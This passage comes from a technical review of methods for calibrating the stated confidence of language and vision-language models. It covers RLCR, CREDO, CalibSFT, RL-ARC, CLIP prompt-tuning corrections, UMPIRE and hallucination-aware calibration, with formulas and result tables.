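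SECL's updates use no labels, although the researchers chose $\tau$ for each model family in preliminary runs. Hedna and colleagues report that the result matches supervised calibration, so SECL is most useful when nobody can grade answers to the new kind of question. If someone can grade them, a fitted correction should reach a similar ECE without changing the weights.

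## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards calibration?

Supervised calibration-tuning mostly grades answers that the model has already written, but in reinforcement learning the answers change during training. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Developers train reasoning models this way on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding problems. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

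That reward encourages confident guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a wrong answer scores the same at 99% confidence as at 10%, and nothing in the training lowers the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward. Afterward, nearly all of its confidence scores were between 0.9 and 1, and their AUROC on the training task was 0.50, no better than chance.

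### Subtracting a Brier penalty

Their alternative is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence $q$ with each answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier penalty from the grade $z$, which is 1 or 0:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2.$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

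$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term disappears when $q=p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. Its expected reward is then $p^2$, so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64, and one with a 60% chance earns 0.36. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence avoids the penalty but earns 0.

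Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule if its average is lowest when the report equals the true probability. The Brier score is one and log loss is another, but log loss doesn't work here. With log loss as the penalty, the best report is still $q=p$, and it earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model reports zero confidence, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. Unless the model has an answer with at least a 65% chance of being right, it earns more by writing nonsense and reporting zero confidence.

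Damani and colleagues derive the general condition. Let a right answer earn $\lambda$, and let $S(q,z)$ be the penalty. With the best report, the average reward rises with $p$ at the rate

$$\lambda-\bigl[S(p,1)-S(p,0)\bigr].$$

For the Brier penalty, the bracket is $1-2p$, which is never more than 1, so $\lambda=1$ is just large enough. For log loss, the bracket is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite reward for correctness is large enough.

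To test this, Damani and colleagues had the model predict the next draw from five options with unknown probabilities after seeing at most five earlier draws. The prompt also allowed the model to answer −1, which is always wrong, with zero confidence. The model trained with log loss gave that answer almost every time and got nothing right. The one trained with the Brier penalty got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, where the prompt offered no such answer, the log-loss model did not collapse. It got 59.5% right with an ECE of 0.07, while the Brier model got 62.1% right with an ECE of 0.03. A model rewarded only for calibration did collapse, learning to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

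### What RLCR gained on Qwen2.5-7B

The main experiment started from the pretrained model and used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. The researchers removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score.

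The comparison methods all score the RLVR model's answers. The two classifiers are separate 7-billion-parameter models fine-tuned on graded answers, one with log loss and the other with the Brier score. The probe is a linear model applied to the last layer, and answer probability is the average probability of the answer's tokens. The right half of the table gives averages over six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and math.

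| Trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, log-loss classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 63.0% | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
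| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR has by far the lowest ECE, at 0.03, but answer probability has the highest AUROC, at 0.72, and required no calibration training. Answer probability's ECE of 0.36 is close to the model's error rate of 37%, so the probabilities must have been near 1 for almost every answer. Damani and colleagues did not apply a post-hoc correction to them. Platt scaling would not have changed the AUROC and, if fitted on graded HotpotQA answers, should have removed most of the calibration error. Most of the difference in ECE therefore comes from comparing a trained score with an uncorrected one.

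The Brier scores support this reading. Assigning 0.63 confidence to every answer from the RLVR model would give a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. Most of the improvement from RLVR's 0.37 to RLCR's 0.21 thus comes from getting the overall level of confidence right, which requires only an estimate of the model's accuracy.

On the other tasks, RLCR's AUROC is 0.68, against 0.60 for answer probability, and rescaling cannot remove this advantage. The fine-tuned classifiers also rank answers less well on these tasks than on HotpotQA, while RLCR ranks them almost as well. But RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still too high to take its scores at face value.

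The researchers repeated the experiment with 15,000 math problems:

| Trained on math | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLVR, log-loss classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| RLVR, Brier classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
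| RLVR, probe | 72.9% | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 52.5% | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 43.8% | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Here answer probability contains almost no information, so a correction could not have made it useful. The classifiers rank math answers much better than plain RLCR does, but they require training and running a second large model. On other tasks, they do not outperform plain RLCR.

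The warm-up was a short supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Plain RLCR had produced generic analyses on math problems, so the researchers had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write analyses for 500 solutions and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. The warm-up gave the best calibration in the table but cut accuracy on other tasks to 43.8%, from 50.9% with plain RLCR. The researchers read the responses and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but it also raised ECE from 0.18 to 0.21 and lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62, perhaps because the unrelated numbers had been easy mistakes to recognize.

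The reward improves calibration more than the written analysis does. Asking the RLVR model from the HotpotQA experiment to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113. A simpler reward that gives 0.5 for "I don't know", under which the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above one half, left the ECE at 0.31.

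RLCR also improved the calibration of two other models. On HotpotQA, it lowered ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

### Reading confidence instead of sampling it

Two studies from 2026 attribute the remaining errors to the confidence numbers that models state. A model that can state any confidence from 0 to 1 tends to use only a few values, so many right and wrong answers get the same score. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found this in Qwen3-8B before training, and neither RLVR nor RLCR fixed it. On math, RLCR's scores allowed only 15 possible thresholds for deciding which answers to accept.

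They point to two costs of writing confidence as text. The first is variance, because the model samples the number like any other token. If its reports average $\bar q$ with variance $v$, the expected penalty against a target $t$ is

$$(\bar q-t)^2+v.$$

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model that reports 0.6 confidence half the time and 0.8 the other half gets a penalty 0.01 higher, on average, than one that always reports 0.7. Training therefore favors reporting one fixed number in any given situation. That number could still differ between situations, but in the experiments it didn't.

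The second drawback is a weak training signal. The reward for a sampled "0.9" shows how good that number was, but not whether a slightly higher or lower one would have been better. A loss applied to a continuous score directly shows which way to adjust the score.

Their method, CREDO, therefore has no written number. After the analysis, the system compares the probabilities of two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

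$$c=\frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high})+P(\text{low})}.$$

This method has the same form as P(True) but adds training. The loss is $(c-t)^2$, where $c$ is the confidence score and the target $t$ is halfway between the answer's grade and the share of the model's eight attempts at that question that were right. If two of the eight were right, the target is 0.625 for a right answer and 0.125 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning still trains the answers, and it gives extra weight to attempts whose outcome was far from the confidence score, such as confident mistakes.

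The mixed target makes training less noisy but introduces a bias. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time, but one of its answers has a 90% chance of being right, judging by its reasoning. By Fan and colleagues' formula, the confidence that minimizes this loss is 0.5625 × 0.9 + 0.4375 × 0.5 ≈ 0.73. So unlike RLCR's loss, this one doesn't reward reporting the true probability for an individual answer. The researchers treat the mixture as regularization. Of the mixtures they tried, this one gave the best accuracy and Brier score, but using only the answer's own grade gave a lower ECE on code.

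They trained Qwen3-8B separately on math and on code and averaged the results over three seeds. In the rows marked "re-read", they replaced the sampled number with an average of the possible numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities for the digits, which requires no further training.

| Qwen3-8B | Math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
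| RLVR, re-read | 70.6% | 0.192 | 0.864 | 58.1% | 0.155 | 0.833 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| RLCR, re-read | 68.2% | 0.163 | 0.852 | 55.3% | 0.080 | 0.818 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

CREDO has the best figures throughout, but the second row matters as much for choosing between retraining and estimation. Re-reading the digits of a model trained only for correctness gave a better ranking than RLCR's stated confidence in both domains. Its ECE stayed high. A post-hoc correction can repair this kind of error, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one.

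One alternative to CREDO is a separate output that predicts whether an answer is right and has no influence on how the model learns to answer. In a test on math with one seed, it reached an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933. It was further behind on code, with an ECE of 0.125 against CREDO's 0.052. At least on math, then, a model can have nearly as good confidence scores without a calibration term in the training of its answers.

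CREDO's gain in accuracy is harder to get that way because it depends partly on the extra weight given to surprising outcomes. Without that weighting, accuracy with the same seed fell from 75.3% to 72.1% on math and from 61.4% to 57.2% on code.

### Widening the range before training

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, still have the model write its confidence as a number, but attribute poor calibration to the narrow range of numbers it uses before reinforcement learning begins. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses to math problems had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses a model samples, so it rarely rewards low confidence.

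If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient that changes this probability is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average over all values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 0.9 in 98% of cases and 0.3 in the other 2%. The average Brier penalty is 0.57 for saying 0.9 and 0.21 for saying 0.3. The gradient in favor of 0.3 is 0.02 × 0.353 = 0.007. If the model used the two numbers equally often, it would be 0.09, about 13 times as large. With eight attempts per question, 0.3 wouldn't appear even once in 85% of cases.

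A model trained with RLCR from such a start barely adjusts its confidence to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program grades the answers.
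2. Each answer gets a confidence target halfway between its own grade and the share of the 50 that were right. Every right answer thus has a target of at least 0.5, and every wrong one at most 0.5.
3. The researchers draw equally many examples for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns the confidence numbers from all the examples, but the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones.

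RLCR or another method then continues from this model. The table gives averages over eight math datasets and eight others:

| Qwen3-8B | Math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
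| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

The supervised stage alone halved the ECE on math but made the ranking on other tasks worse than before training. Reinforcement learning then made that ranking better than before training. The combination also beat RLCR alone when Wang and colleagues repeated both with three seeds, and CalibSFT improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

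On math, the model used a wider range of confidence values when RLCR followed CalibSFT, equivalent to about 49 equally common values by an entropy-based measure, compared with about 7 for RLCR alone. But the supervised stage also gave RLCR a better-calibrated starting point, so the wider range may not explain all of the gain. Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used Qwen3-8B and the same source of math problems, but neither team tested the other's method.

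### Adding confidence in the reasoning

RLCR's formula ensures that better answers get a higher reward, but training with it may still find them less easily than training with a plain reward for correctness. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, used math problems to train a Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It reached 59.5% accuracy with RLVR but only 52.1% with RLCR. Fan and colleagues also found a small loss in accuracy, as the earlier table shows.

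One possible reason is the $p^2$ in the formula. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the average reward in RLVR but only 0.0075 in RLCR, so RLCR gives very little reward for early progress on hard questions.

RL-ARC has the model state two numbers, its confidence $c_a$ in the answer and its confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning. The reward is RLCR's, minus

$$\begin{cases}0.4\,(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\[2pt] 0.15\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

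A right answer with confidence $c_a=0.9$ earns 0.99 if the model's confidence in its reasoning, $c_r$, is also 0.9, but 0.926 if $c_r$ is 0.5. When the answer is wrong, confidence in the reasoning adds to the penalty. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, so $c_r$ depends on the model's own assessment and on whether the answer was right.

The extra terms slightly shift which reported confidence earns the highest average reward. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, the average reward is highest at $c_a=0.47$ and $c_r=0.34$. The reward therefore trains the model to be a little underconfident. This helps if the model is overconfident on new tasks, but the shift is too small to explain the whole gain.

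In the next table, the trained estimator is a separate model that predicts whether the RLVR model's answer is right. All training used math problems, and the other tasks are three reasoning tests and three factual ones.

| Model and method | Math: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR, answer probability | 56.9% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 47.6% | 0.47 | 0.51 |
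| Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR, trained estimator | 56.9% | 0.21 | 0.72 | 47.6% | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.58 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 0.60 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR, answer probability | 66.6% | 0.29 | 0.76 | 47.2% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR, trained estimator | 66.6% | 0.20 | 0.83 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 0.76 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
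| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 0.83 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RL-ARC recovers most of the accuracy that RLCR lost on Qwen2.5-7B and has the lowest ECE in every comparison. The separately trained estimator ranks math answers at least as well as RL-ARC but ranks answers on other tasks less well, much like the classifiers in Damani and colleagues' math experiment. Of the two added terms, the penalty for wrong answers alone gave Qwen2.5-7B an ECE of 0.15 on other tasks, while the term for right answers alone gave an ECE of 0.21 but slightly higher accuracy.

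In a control experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled RL-ARC's confidence scores among the answers, which removed any link between a score and its answer. On unfamiliar tasks, the shuffled scores had an ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.27. RL-ARC's real scores did better, at 0.16 and 0.26, but RLCR's real scores did slightly worse than RL-ARC's shuffled ones, at 0.20 and 0.28. On these tasks, both methods mostly taught the model how confident to be overall, and very little about which of its answers were right.

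## Is the choice different for models that read images?

A model that answers questions about an image can misread or ignore the image, which adds a source of error that text questions don't have. Researchers can also blur the image, black it out or remove it, and see whether the model's confidence changes.

The evidence differs between two types of model. Image-text classifiers such as CLIP choose from a fixed list of labels, and their confidence is the probability they assign to the chosen label. Models such as Qwen3-VL write their answers as text, so they have all the difficulties of a chatbot and those of reading an image.

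### How CLIP scores labels

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same size. To classify a photo, the system writes a sentence for every label, such as "a photo of a dog", and compares each sentence's vector $t_k$ with the image's vector $v$. All the vectors have length 1, so the product $v\cdot t_k$ measures how closely their directions match. The probability of label $k$ is

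$$p_k=\frac{e^{v\cdot t_k/0.01}}{\sum_j e^{v\cdot t_j/0.01}}.$$

Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If three labels have similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.22, their probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Each label has only one sentence, so a correct answer doesn't lose probability to other wordings.

CLIP is fairly well calibrated without further training. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 0.043 on 11 image datasets. But calibration also depends on the wording of the text prompt. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) compares 80 handwritten prompt templates and finds that some have similar accuracy but very different ECE. On Caltech101, a set of object photos, *A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.057 for the template "a [label]", compared with 81.1% and 0.093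 for "there are [label] objects".

### Why tuning the prompt upsets calibration

Prompt tuning replaces words such as "a photo of a" with trainable vectors. CLIP's own weights stay fixed, but the new vectors change its output, much as a LoRA adapter does.

One common method, CoOp, fits the vectors to a small number of labeled images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tested seven tuning methods on 11 datasets, using 16 labeled images for each class in the tuning set. The tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones. A single temperature can't repair both errors, because one requires sharper probabilities and the other flatter ones:

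| CoOp, average ECE over 11 datasets | Classes used in tuning | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.030 | 0.138 |
| Temperature fitted on the tuned classes | 0.026 | 0.130 |
| Temperature fitted on the new classes | 0.131 | 0.076 |
| Distance-aware calibration | 0.030 | 0.070 |

A temperature fitted on the tuned classes can even worsen calibration on new ones. With ProDA, another tuning method, the temperature lowered the ECE on ImageNet's tuned classes from 0.048 to 0.019 but raised it on the new classes from 0.016 to 0.039.

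Distance-aware calibration, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, gives each new class its own adjustment. They noticed that tuning moves the text vectors of new classes away from those of the tuned classes, and that the model is more overconfident on the classes that end up farther away. The method therefore measures the average distance from a new label's vector to its five nearest tuned classes, before tuning ($d$) and after it ($d'$). When the model predicts that label, the system multiplies all the logits by

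$$\gamma=\frac{e^{-d'}}{e^{-d}}=e^{-(d'-d)}.$$

If the distance grows from 0.6 to 0.9, the factor is 0.74, and the confidence of 0.71 in the earlier example falls to 0.63. The adjustment uses only the label names, so it needs no images of the new classes and no graded answers. It helps most where tuning harmed calibration the most. It made almost no difference for KgCoOp, a method whose ECE on new classes was already 0.044.

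Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) uses no labels. For each image, it makes 64 altered copies, keeps the 10% on which CLIP's predictions are most certain, and averages the predicted probabilities for those copies. It then adjusts the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of that average. Entropy is lowest when one label has all the probability, so this step increases confidence whether or not the label is right. In tests by Liang and colleagues, TPT raised average accuracy from 64.0% to 65.2%, but ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.113.

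### Spreading the labels or fitting a temperature

One repair adds a term to the tuning objective. Among templates with similar accuracy, Yoon and colleagues found that ECE was lower when the labels' text vectors were more spread out. The correlation averaged −0.70 for one version of CLIP and −0.76 for another. Their method, C-TPT, therefore rewards spread while it tunes the prompt. For $N$ labels whose vectors have the average $\bar t$, it minimizes

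$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TPT}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\lVert t_k-\bar t\,\rVert,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TPT}}$ is the entropy that TPT minimizes and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the spread.

Ahamed and colleagues object that labels can all be far from the average and still be close to one another. Suppose four vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, two at 0° and two at 180°. Their average is the center, so every vector is 1 away from it, the largest possible distance, yet the two labels in each pair are indistinguishable. Their method, A-TPT, maximizes the smallest angle between any two labels, which would place the four vectors 90° apart.

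Neither kind of spread depends on how often the model is right, so both methods can overshoot, as CALM's entropy term can.

The other repair leaves the tuned prompt alone and corrects the probabilities afterwards. Liang and colleagues first tried something even simpler: they kept the label that TPT chose but reported the untuned model's confidence. This alone gave a lower average ECE than C-TPT. Their full method, CoTS, fits a temperature for each image by solving

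$$\min_\tau\ \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\Bigl(\max_k p_k^{\mathrm{tuned}}(x_i;\tau)-\max_k p_k^{\mathrm{untuned}}(x_i)\Bigr)^2,$$

where $\Omega$ contains the altered copies $x_i$ on which the tuned model is most certain. Like DACA for language models, it borrows its confidence level from an earlier, better-calibrated version of the model and needs no labels. A variant, E-CoTS, also averages the predictions for the original image and the altered copies, which can change the chosen label.

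The table shows averages over the 11 datasets and over four harder variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and artistic renditions:

| Method | 11 datasets: accuracy | ECE | ImageNet variants: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 64.0% | 0.043 | 57.2% | 0.050 |
| TPT | 65.2% | 0.113 | 60.7% | 0.119 |
| C-TPT | 64.6% | 0.052 | 59.3% | 0.067 |
| A-TPT | 64.1% | 0.043 | 58.2% | 0.043 |
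| CoTS | 65.2% | 0.043 | 60.7% | 0.053 |
| E-CoTS | 65.2% | 0.043 | 63.0% | 0.054 |

A-TPT has the lowest ECE on the ImageNet variants, but it loses most of the accuracy gained from tuning. TPT raised accuracy there by 3.5 percentage points, while A-TPT raised it by only 1.0. On the 11 datasets, the gains were 1.2 points for TPT and 0.2 for A-TPT. Much of A-TPT's good calibration may come from staying close to the untuned model. CoTS has nearly the same ECE and keeps TPT's full accuracy gain, because a temperature can't change which label is most probable.

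CoTS matches the untuned model's confidence, so it works less well when that model is poorly calibrated. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that classifiers often get wrong, an older version of CLIP based on the ResNet-50 network had an ECE of 0.212 before any tuning. TPT raised it to 0.310, and CoTS brought it down only to 0.175. Matching the untuned model's confidence also leaves the tuned model slightly underconfident if tuning has made it more accurate, but the accuracy gain is only one to four points, which limits this error.

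For CLIP, correcting confidence after tuning is the better default, because tuning for calibration lowers accuracy and reduces ECE little or not at all compared with a correction that needs no labels.

### When the answer doesn't come from the image

A model that writes its answers can answer a question about an image without using the image. If asked the color of the banana in a photo, it can say "yellow" because bananas usually are. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) call this visual ungroundedness in *Grounded or Guessing?*. They cite earlier findings that some parts of these models attend up to five times more strongly to text than to visual tokens, and that replacing the image with a blank one can leave the answer probabilities almost unchanged.

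An ungrounded answer of "yellow" to a question about a banana's color can be right, since most bananas are yellow. If the banana in the photo is green, the model may still give "yellow" a high probability, repeat it in every sample and state high confidence in it, so token likelihood, sample agreement and verbalized confidence can all miss the error.

### Measuring the spread of sampled answers

UMPIRE, a method for models that take in images, audio or video, combines two signs of uncertainty: how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, and how improbable the model finds them. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, sample $k$ answers and take the model's last-layer vector at the end of each one. With these vectors, scaled to length 1, as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, the uncertainty is

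$$V=\frac{1}{2k}\ln\det\bigl(\Phi\Phi^{\top}+\epsilon I\bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite.

The determinant measures the squared volume that the vectors span. For two answers whose vectors have similarity $c$, it is about $1-c^2$. That is 0.02 for two near-paraphrases ($c=0.99$) and 0.75 for two different answers ($c=0.5$), so the first term rises from −0.98 to −0.07.

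Without its weight $\alpha$, the second term estimates the chance that two sampled answers are worded differently. For the five ways of answering the question about Australia's capital, this chance is 0.74, but the chance that two answers name different cities is only 0.46. The first term helps distinguish paraphrases from answers that differ in meaning, because paraphrases have similar vectors.

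UMPIRE needs no graded answers, but it isn't strictly training-free. The researchers set $\alpha$ so that the two terms are similar in size on a sample of questions, and they used 5% of each dataset to rescale the result to between 0 and 1.

On five image datasets with LLaVA-v1.5-13B, UMPIRE had an average AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.792 for EigenScore, which measures only the spread of the vectors, and 0.773 for semantic entropy. UMPIRE also had the lowest ECE, at 0.070, compared with 0.194 for semantic entropy. Much of that difference came from the scale of the scores, because after Platt scaling on graded answers, UMPIRE's ECE was 0.029 and the best competitor's was 0.036.

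To check whether UMPIRE's score depends on the image, Lau and colleagues kept the sampled answers fixed and recomputed the score with a black image. UMPIRE's AUROC fell, while EigenScore's hardly changed, so the probabilities in UMPIRE's second term contain information from the image. But UMPIRE can still miss ungrounded answers. If the model gives the answer "yellow" every time with high probability, both terms are low and the answer looks certain, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

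UMPIRE did much worse in an independent test by Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), who applied it to three other models on questions about medical images in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*. Its AUROC ranged from 0.505 to 0.689, depending on the model and the type of question. One of their three datasets was VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions on which Lau and colleagues had measured 0.800 with their own model. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and the mix of questions differed, but they show that an average from one model doesn't reliably predict how well UMPIRE will work on another.

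### Correcting confidence on medical images

Byun and colleagues tested eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, and all of them were overconfident. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, answered 60.5% of the questions correctly, but its average confidence, measured by agreement among its sampled answers, was 94.3%. Larger models in the same family were sometimes more accurate but not reliably better calibrated. Asking a model to reason step by step didn't reliably help either.

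Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error. It cut the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. As expected, the AUROC didn't change. On closed questions it was between 0.52 and 0.60, so although the corrected scores reflected the overall error rate, they barely identified the wrong answers.

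Improving the ranking requires a second source of information. The researchers used VASE, an existing measure of hallucination, meaning an answer that the image doesn't support. VASE samples ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered version, then computes an entropy from the contrast between the two sets. Their method, hallucination-aware calibration (HAC), combines the confidence $c$ with this hallucination score $h$:

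$$s=\sigma(a\,c+b\,h+d).$$

The parameters $a$, $b$ and $d$ are fitted to graded answers. Suppose $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $d=-0.5$, and two answers both have a confidence of 0.9. If the first has a hallucination score of 0.2 and the second 1.5, their corrected scores are 0.75 and 0.45. Platt scaling on the confidence alone would give both answers the same score.

Fitting three numbers takes few labels. Between 10 and 25 graded answers gave most of the benefit, and the results leveled off at 100 to 200. Averaged over all eight models, HAC raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a calibration error similar to that of the standard corrections. The gain was larger on open-ended questions, at 0.073. The table shows three of the models on those questions:

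| AUROC, open-ended questions | Sample agreement: Platt | Sample agreement: HAC | Stated confidence: Platt | Stated confidence: HAC | Semantic entropy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.643 | 0.750 | 0.710 | 0.771 | 0.666 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.614 | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.706 | 0.725 | 0.603 | 0.703 | 0.723 |

Stated confidence improves the most, but part of the benefit comes from sampling more answers. For InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, semantic entropy alone ranks the answers slightly better than stated confidence does with HAC. Altering the image also seems to help, since the AUROC was lower when the researchers replaced VASE with semantic entropy inside HAC.

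On closed questions, VASE was only weakly related to whether an answer was right, and HAC's results were mixed. Replacing VASE with the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" raised the AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. The framework is therefore useful for combining signals, but someone has to find the right signal for each type of question.

### Training a probe with the image blacked out

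Khanmohammadi and colleagues propose BICR (blind-image contrastive ranking), which uses altered images only while training a probe. The answering model stays frozen. For each training question, they run the model once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size, and record the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A small neural network turns each state into a confidence score, $\hat p^{\,\mathrm{real}}$ or $\hat p^{\,\mathrm{black}}$.

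Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BCE}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Brier}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{rank}}.$$

The first is log loss for predicting whether the answer to the real image is right, with weights that offset an uneven number of right and wrong answers. The second is the Brier score of the same predictions. The third applies only to correct answers and is the average of

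$$\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma-(\hat p^{\,\mathrm{real}}-\hat p^{\,\mathrm{black}})\bigr).$$

With a margin $\gamma$ of 0.2, scores of 0.8 for the real image and 0.7 for the black one give a penalty of 0.1. If the score for the black image falls to 0.6 or below, the penalty is zero. The penalty doesn't apply to wrong answers, because an answer can be wrong whether or not the model used the image.

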